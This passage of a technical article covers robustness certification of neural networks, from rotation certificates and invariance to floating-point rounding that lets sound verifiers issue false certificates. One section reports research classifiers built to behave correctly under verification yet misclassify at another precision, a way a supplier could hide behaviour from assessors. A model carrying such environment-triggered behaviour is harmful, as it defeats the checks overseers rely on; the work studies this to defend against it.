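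*Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* extends this approach to a camera that moves in three dimensions. The 2026 paper's verifier certified 69 per cent of CIFAR-10 cases when the camera rolled by up to 5 degrees, but only 10 per cent when it tilted up or down by the same amount. It certified no cases on a set of German traffic signs, whatever the camera movement. But 178 of the traffic-sign runs timed out, so it is unknown whether the network is vulnerable in many of those cases.

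All these certificates assume a particular formula for the transformation, including how it fills the empty corners of a rotated image. A photograph taken with a tilted camera may lie outside the certified set, because it shows real scenery in those corners and the camera's sensor records new pixel values instead of averaging those of an existing image.

### Voting over random angles

Randomised smoothing can also protect against rotations if the program adds noise to the angle instead of the pixels. The program rotates the image by many random angles, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and returns the network's most common answer. Suppose σ is 10 degrees and the most common answer has a probability of at least 99 per cent. By the same formula as before, rotating the image by less than 10 × 2.33 degrees, or about 23 degrees, will not change the answer.

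The proof carries over because rotating the image by 15 degrees adds 15 to every random angle. Successive shifts add exactly when an image is shifted cyclically by whole pixels, but successive rotations add only approximately, because each one averages neighbouring pixels. Rotating by 15 degrees and then by 10 gives a slightly blurrier picture than rotating once by 25, and a valid certificate must also bound the effect of this difference. *TSS: Transformation-Specific Smoothing for Robustness Certification*, by Linyi Li and colleagues (2021), does so and reports a certified accuracy of 30.4 per cent on ImageNet for rotations of up to 30 degrees. Other researchers have extended the method to three-dimensional data and to smooth distortions of an image.

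### Using invariance to enlarge a certificate

If a network is invariant to some transformations, a certificate for small changes also covers some inputs outside its radius. *Invariance-Aware Randomized Smoothing Certificates* (Schuchardt and Günnemann, 2022) studies this for point clouds, which are lists of points in space such as a laser scanner produces. Suppose rotating or shifting a cloud never changes the network's answer, and an ordinary certificate covers every change of ℓ2 size below r. Then an altered cloud must get the same answer as the original if some rotation or shift brings it within r of the original.

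Suppose a cloud of 100 points has a certificate of radius 0.5, and someone moves every point 0.1 to the right and also moves the points individually, by a total ℓ2 size of 0.3 with no further overall shift. The shift alone has size √(100 × 0.1²) = 1, and the whole change has size √(1² + 0.3²) ≈ 1.04, so the ordinary certificate does not cover it. If the network is shift-invariant, only the 0.3 counts, and the answer is certain to stay the same. For rotations, the program first rotates the altered cloud to fit the original as closely as possible and then measures the remaining distance.

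This requires the smoothed classifier to be invariant as well. Schuchardt and Günnemann proved that it is invariant if the base network is, because Gaussian noise has the same distribution in every direction. Their result does not apply to a network that has only learned from augmented data.

They tested the method on point clouds made from MNIST digits, combining a random change of size 0.1 with a rotation of up to 10 degrees. Ordinary smoothing certified almost nothing beyond 2 degrees, while the angle hardly affected the invariance-aware certificates. Ordinary smoothing failed because, with their settings (σ = 0.1 and 10,000 samples), its certificates cannot have a radius above about 0.32. A typical MNIST cloud has an ℓ2 norm of 10.67, so a rotation of 2 degrees moves it by about 0.37.

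They proved that, for shifts, the vote and the invariance alone cannot give a larger certificate. For rotations a stronger certificate exists, but in this experiment it never certified a point cloud that the simpler one had missed. The method does not yet cover rotations of ordinary images, because rotating an image requires interpolating between pixels.

### When a network is too invariant

A 6 turned by 180 degrees becomes a 9. The averaged network in the quarter-turn example would give both digits the same answer, so it would be wrong about one of them. The group must therefore contain only transformations that leave the correct label unchanged.

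Requiring invariance only to small rotations does not avoid the problem. If rotating any input by up to 10 degrees never changed a classifier's answer, the classifier would give the same answer for a 6 and a 9, because eighteen rotations of 10 degrees turn one into the other. A certificate for rotations of up to 10 degrees around one upright 6 does not have this consequence, because it does not cover rotating the image any further. Assessors should therefore ask for stability around particular images, and for exact invariance only where every transformation in the group preserves the label.

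For some tasks the right answer should change when the image is rotated. Rosenfeld and colleagues mention the question "Is the squirrel climbing up?", whose answer depends on which way up the picture is. *Readable Yet Unpredictable* (2026) describes a test in which eight vision-language models had to predict what a piece of text would read after being rotated by 180 degrees. No model was right more than 6.2 per cent of the time with any of the five prompts.

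Jörn-Henrik Jacobsen and colleagues showed in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2019) that an image classifier's output can also stay the same when the image changes in ways that obviously matter. They used networks that can run backwards, from the final layer to an image. The final layer contained the class scores and other numbers that were not used for classification. They combined the class scores from one image with the other numbers from a second image and ran the network backwards. The resulting image looked like the second but had exactly the class scores of the first. This is the reverse of an ordinary adversarial example, because the image looked different but got the same classification.

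Certifying that a network's answer will stay the same under small changes to an input can guarantee a mistake, because some of those changes alter the correct answer. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), Florian Tramèr and colleagues altered handwritten digits by amounts that some networks could provably withstand, and asked people to label the results. People often saw a different digit, while the networks kept their original answer, as the certificates required. The team also found that defences against ordinary adversarial examples made networks more likely to keep their answer when the digit had changed.

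A large ℓ∞ limit makes these changes easy to produce. With a limit of 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, a black background can rise to 0.4 and white ink can fall to 0.6, which is enough to fade part of a stroke and draw a new one almost as bright. Certified accuracy uses the original image's label, so a network is marked correct for keeping that label even when people read the altered image as another digit. A higher certified accuracy at such a limit may therefore partly reflect a failure to respond to changes that alter the digit.

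### Conditions that rule out adversarial examples

Gal and Smith (2018), in *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples*, combine invariance with a second requirement, that the network's uncertainty be high on any input unlike its training data. They define an adversarial example as either a slightly changed image that the network confidently assigns to a different class, or an input far from all training data, such as meaningless noise, that it confidently assigns to any class.

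Their proof is for two classes and takes a probability above 90 per cent, for instance, as confident:

1. The network gives each training image its correct class with certainty. Because the network is invariant to every transformation that preserves the label, this also holds for all transformed versions of the training images.
2. The network's probabilities change gradually. Around each of these images there is therefore a ball, possibly very small, in which the network still confidently gives the same class.
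3. Outside all the balls, the network is unsure, so both classes have probabilities between 10 and 90 per cent.
4. Every input is either inside a ball, where the answer is confident and correct, or outside, where it is not confident. Neither kind is an adversarial example.

The argument needs both conditions. Gal and Smith illustrate this with two high-dimensional spheres, one inside the other, where the task is to tell which sphere a point is on. In earlier research, a network trained on 50 million points still had adversarial examples on the spheres. A network that is invariant to rotation needs only one training point from each sphere, because rotations of that point cover the sphere. But this network could still be confident about points far from both spheres. If a network is unsure away from its training data but has no invariance, it avoids confident mistakes by rejecting almost every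 new point, which makes it useless.

Step 4 also assumes that the correct label is the same throughout each ball. If a ball around a 3 is large enough to contain an 8, the network is confidently wrong about the 8, as in the experiment by Tramèr and colleagues.

Gal and Smith do not claim that any real network meets their conditions. Nobody can list all the transformations that preserve the label of a photograph, and standard networks are not exactly invariant even to shifts. The uncertainty condition is also hard to meet. In theory, a Bayesian neural network's predictions become uncertain away from its data, because the many weight settings that fit the data give different predictions there. Whether this happens in practice depends on the architecture and on how well the program approximates the posterior distribution.

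They tested this with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which draws weights from the posterior accurately but takes too much computation for large networks. On artificial images of three digits, an attack that could change each value by up to 0.1 altered the label on 14 per cent of images, and random noise of the same size altered it on 10 per cent. For an ordinary network, the figures were 52 and 3 per cent. The attack calculated each gradient from a single new set of weights, so an attack that averaged over many sets might have succeeded more often.

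Dropout at prediction time, an approximation that needs less computation, left holes, which are regions far from the training data where the network was still confident. Gal and Smith searched for these holes and produced meaningless images that a dropout network classified with over 90 per cent confidence. They made only 15 attempts, of which about three quarters succeeded. An ensemble of dropout networks had fewer holes, but some remained.

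## Checking that the running program computes the function that was analysed

Most of the proofs described so far assume that the learned function is computed in exact arithmetic. The deployed program rounds nearly every intermediate result, and the effect of the rounding can depend on the machine. Rounding can break even exact invariance. When an averaged network adds up its margins for the four quarter-turns, rotating the image changes the order in which it adds them, so the rounded totals can differ slightly.

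### Why the order of addition matters

Computers usually store numbers in floating point, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits. With three decimal digits, 1,230 + 23.4 gives 1,250 instead of 1,253.4. Double precision, which uses 64 bits per number, keeps 53 binary digits, so it has no way to store 2⁵³ + 1. If the computer rounds down, that sum becomes 2⁵³, and therefore

2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ = 0, but 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 = 1.

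A program's output also depends on its numerical precision. In 32-bit single precision, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0, while double precision gives the correct answer, 1.

Longer sums have more possible results. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines, describes adding the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders. The exact total is zero, but the computer produced 102 different totals, all smaller than 10⁻¹⁶.

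A network's computation consists mostly of long sums, and the hardware and software determine the order of the terms. Some processors add more numbers at once than others, so they group the terms differently. A program may also divide a sum among several processor cores and add the partial sums at the end.

### Differences between machines

*Causes and Effects of Unanticipated Numerical Deviations in Neural Network Inference Frameworks* (Schlögl, Hofer and Böhme, 2023) describes a network that labelled the same image "shirt" on two Intel processors and "coat" on an AMD one. Finding such an image took a deliberate search, because the two classes had to be almost exactly tied. On the Intel processors, the network's confidence in "shirt" was 0.50000011. It labelled another image "shirt" on all three processors, with confidence that differed only in the eighth decimal place.

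In their main experiment, Schlögl and colleagues ran image classifiers on 75 computer configurations and obtained up to 26 different lists of class probabilities for a single network and image. Ordinary processors gave the same result on every run, but results often differed between processors. Every graphics processor gave different results from the others, and 39 of their 99 outputs also varied from run to run. The software, an older version of TensorFlow, timed several convolution algorithms before the first run and chose the fastest for each layer. It timed each algorithm only once, so a brief delay could change the choice. In 33 runs on one graphics processor, it used six sequences of algorithms, which produced four different results. The label rarely changed, so an accuracy test would not have revealed the differences.

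Later work found similar problems on newer hardware. *Mind the Gap* (2025) compares the outputs of 87,840 models across several types of AI chip. With identical input, one operation always gave the same result on NVIDIA hardware but gave three different results over 10,000 runs on AMD hardware. Another operation appeared to be wrong on one platform in a way that no allowance for rounding would cover. Researchers at BIFOLD, an AI institute in Berlin, have made images that the same model classifies differently depending on which mathematical library the program uses.

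### Language models without random draws

If a chatbot's program always takes the most probable token instead of drawing one at random, the same question should always get the same reply. Thinking Machines tested this by giving Qwen3-235B, a large language model with public weights, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times. The model produced 80 different replies. All 1,000 replies began with the same 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

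Thinking Machines found that a language model's replies to the same prompt can vary because of changes in batch size, the number of requests that the server processes together. When the batch is large, each core of the graphics processor can calculate whole sums by itself, but when it is small, the program splits each sum among several cores to keep them busy, which changes the order of addition. A user's reply can therefore depend on how many other people are using the server. A common explanation is instead that the cores finish in an unpredictable order, but running a language model normally involves no step whose order depends on timing.

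The remedy is to add the terms of each sum in the same order whatever the batch size. With this change, all 1,000 replies were identical. In a test with a smaller model, the change increased the time for 1,000 replies from 26 seconds to 42. A different graphics processor or software version could still give different replies.

Zhu, Thai and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Numerical Instability in LLM Inference*, studied differences between graphics processors and traced most of the error to the points where one operation passes its result to the next. The program calculates in 32 bits but rounds each result to 16 bits before passing it on, and the resulting rounding errors grow from layer to layer. On medical exam questions, answers rarely changed while the accumulated error was small, but changed much more often once it was large enough to close the gap between the two most probable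 tokens.

Using 32 bits throughout made the models 4.2 to 13.1 times slower. Zhu and colleagues developed a method that keeps extra precision in selected calculations and adds 70 to 120 per cent to the time per token. In their tests, the models' answers were as reproducible with this method as with 32 bits throughout.

Whether a numerical difference matters depends on the margin. *Reliability Testing of Medical Model Performance under Distributed Deployment* (2026) makes the same point about medical images. In an example from *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models* (2026), three systems ran the same model on a question about the 1966 World Cup. The scores differed on all three, but the most probable token changed on only one.

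### When a sound verifier is wrong about the program

*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) proved that a verifier can be sound for the exact function and still issue false certificates for the deployed network. The proof uses only a sum of fixed numbers. A verifier can calculate an interval that always contains the exact total by rounding the lower end down and the upper end up at every step. If it adds the numbers in the order 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1, no step needs rounding and the interval contains only 1. A program that adds them in the order 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ can output 0, which lies outside that interval. If the verifier had used the program's order, its interval would have run from 0 to 2 and contained both results.

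The theorem applies to any program that might add numbers in any order. For some numbers, and some order in which the verifier adds them, its interval misses an output the program can produce. Networks have the same problem because they contain such sums. Verifying in exact arithmetic does not help, because the proof would still be about the exact total. Adding the numbers from largest to smallest does not reliably give the lowest possible result, and Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the order that gives the lowest result is NP-hard.

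They also tested eight verifiers, some in several configurations, on MNIST classifiers that they had altered to behave differently in different environments. One classified 98.11 per cent of test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic but 0.11 per cent in 32-bit arithmetic. Every verifier certified images for a classifier that would misclassify nearly all of them when run at a different precision from the verifier's.

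The test shows that a dishonest supplier could hide a network's behaviour from an assessor who verifies only the exact function. It does not measure how often ordinary networks have the problem, because the researchers designed these classifiers to mislead.

### Certificates that allow for rounding

Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, looked for the problem in ordinary networks too. He tested a certifier that calculates in exact fractions and has a machine-checked proof of correctness. Lipschitz certificates tend to understate how robust a network is, and this margin might have absorbed the rounding errors. For three ordinary image classifiers, he found false certificates, but only at radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. At the usual radii of 0.141 to 0.3, he found no ordinary digital image that refuted a certificate.

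The result changed when he altered the weights to magnify the rounding errors. The altered MNIST network still classified 98.33 per cent of test images correctly, and the certifier issued certificates for 9,549 of the 10,000. The search proved 24 of these certificates false. For a similarly altered CIFAR-10 network, it proved 370 certificates false, or 7.9 per cent. The certifier could not detect the difference because it did not examine the rounding.

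No Lipschitz constant can describe the running program, since rounding can make its output jump by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. Murray therefore keeps the constant L of the exact function and adds separate allowances for rounding. In the notation of the earlier radius formula, an image has a valid certificate of radius ε if

margin > L√2 · ε + E₁ + E₂.

The margin is the one the program computes for the original image. E₁ bounds how far rounding can move that margin from its exact value. The middle step of the proof uses L to bound how much the exact margin can fall within the radius. E₂ bounds the effect of rounding on the margin of any image within the radius. If L is 1, ε is 0.9 and the margin is 1.4, the Lipschitz term is about 1.27, which leaves about 0.13 for E₁ and E₂ together.

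Murray calculates the allowances from a bound that holds for every order of addition. For a sum of n products, the rounding error is at most (1 + u)ⁿ − 1 times the sum of the products' absolute values, plus a tiny amount for numbers close to zero. In 32-bit arithmetic u is 2⁻²⁴, so the limit for 3,072 products is about 0.018 per cent of that sum. In 16-bit arithmetic u is 2⁻¹¹ and the limit is about 350 per cent. That is too large for Murray's method to certify anything, although language models commonly run at 16 bits.

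The next table gives the certified accuracy of three networks in 32-bit arithmetic. For the last column, Murray also ran each network in 64-bit arithmetic and used measurements from that run to reduce the worst-case allowances.

| Network | Radius | Ignoring rounding | Worst-case allowances | Allowances reduced by measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 95.40% | 95.17% | 95.31% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.25 | 79.54% | 78.47% | 79.08% |
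| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 35.95% | 16.96% | 27.52% |

The loss on CIFAR-10 is large because the rounding allowances grow with the ℓ2 norm of the input, and CIFAR-10 images have a large norm compared with the certified radius. The size of the network is not the cause, since a network with the same architecture that classifies handwritten characters lost less than one point. An older verifier that accounts for rounding did worse on the same CIFAR-10 network, where certified accuracy fell from 41.26 to 3.00 per cent even though Murray had made the verifier's rounding allowances too lenient.

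Murray's certifier takes 2 to 16 milliseconds per input on a laptop, but it handles only fully connected ReLU networks. The theory does not yet cover special-purpose chips or programs that merge several operations into one.

### Removing the dependence on order

Fixed-point arithmetic stores every number as a whole multiple of a fixed step, such as 1/1,024. Adding these numbers in any order gives the same total, provided the total stays within the format's range. Rounding still occurs elsewhere, but Szász and colleagues point out that the rounding error has a known limit, so a verifier can account for it. The assessor must then verify the fixed-point version of the network, because rounding the weights changes the learned function.

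A model stored in integers can still give different results between implementations of the same operations. *The Integer Alibi* (2026) examines this in 8-bit integer language models. Such models usually keep some calculations in floating point.

Another option is to fix the order of every addition and have the verifier follow it. Interval bounds are then valid for the running program if the verifier uses the same precision and rounding rules. This requires detailed knowledge of the software and the chip. TensorFlow has a setting that makes it use the first available convolution algorithm instead of the fastest. But Schlögl and colleagues note that different graphics processors support different algorithms, so the order would be fixed only for one type of processor.

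### How VNN-COMP 2026 checks counterexamples

The verification competition VNN-COMP has to decide whether reported counterexamples are real, and rounding makes some cases unclear. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that violated the problem's constraints by a small amount. Ladner and colleagues explain that this changed the problem, so one program could correctly prove the original property while another received credit for an input slightly outside the permitted set.

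In 2026, a counterexample's input had to lie exactly within the set. The organisers ran the network on that input with a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a standard program for running networks, on an ordinary processor. If the output broke the property exactly, the counterexample was correct. If the output came within 10⁻⁴ of breaking it, the program that submitted the counterexample still received full points, but the organisers did not use the counterexample to penalise programs that had reported a proof.

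Suppose a property requires an output to stay below 5, and a program reports an input for which it calculated 5.00001. If the reference run gives 4.99995, the counterexample is still accepted because it falls within the tolerance. If another program has proved that the output stays below 5, both programs get full points for contradictory answers.

Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the reference run also rounds, so it may not give the exact function's output. Fixing the software version makes the competition's decisions reproducible, but it doesn't show whether a borderline counterexample is valid on other machines.

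### A check before deployment

An assessor can compare the analysed function with the running program in four steps:

1. Record the environment: the processor, the number of cores, the precision, the batch sizes, and the versions and settings of the software.
2. Run a varied set of inputs through the deployed program and through a 64-bit version with the same weights. Repeat the runs with different batch sizes and on every type of machine in use, and note the largest difference in any margin. If only the individual scores are available, double the largest difference between scores, because the two scores in a margin can move in opposite directions.
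3. Compare that difference with the smallest margin that the verifier has proved. If the proved margin is 0.2 and the largest difference is 0.0003, there is ample room. If the proved margin is 0.0001, the certificate may be false for the running program. Many verifiers stop as soon as their lower bound is above zero, so it is better to ask from the start for a proof that the margin stays above a chosen value, such as 0.01.
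4. Repeat the check after any change of hardware, precision or software. An update can change the order of addition even when every weight stays the same.

An untested input could produce a larger difference than any measured. For a network from an untrusted supplier, the assessor needs a proved limit on rounding error, like Murray's, because the classifiers altered by Szász and colleagues would pass the measurement check in any environment that did not trigger their hidden behaviour. Attacks and held-out tests should also use the deployed program, because an adversarial example found there is a real failure even if the exact function would have answered correctly.
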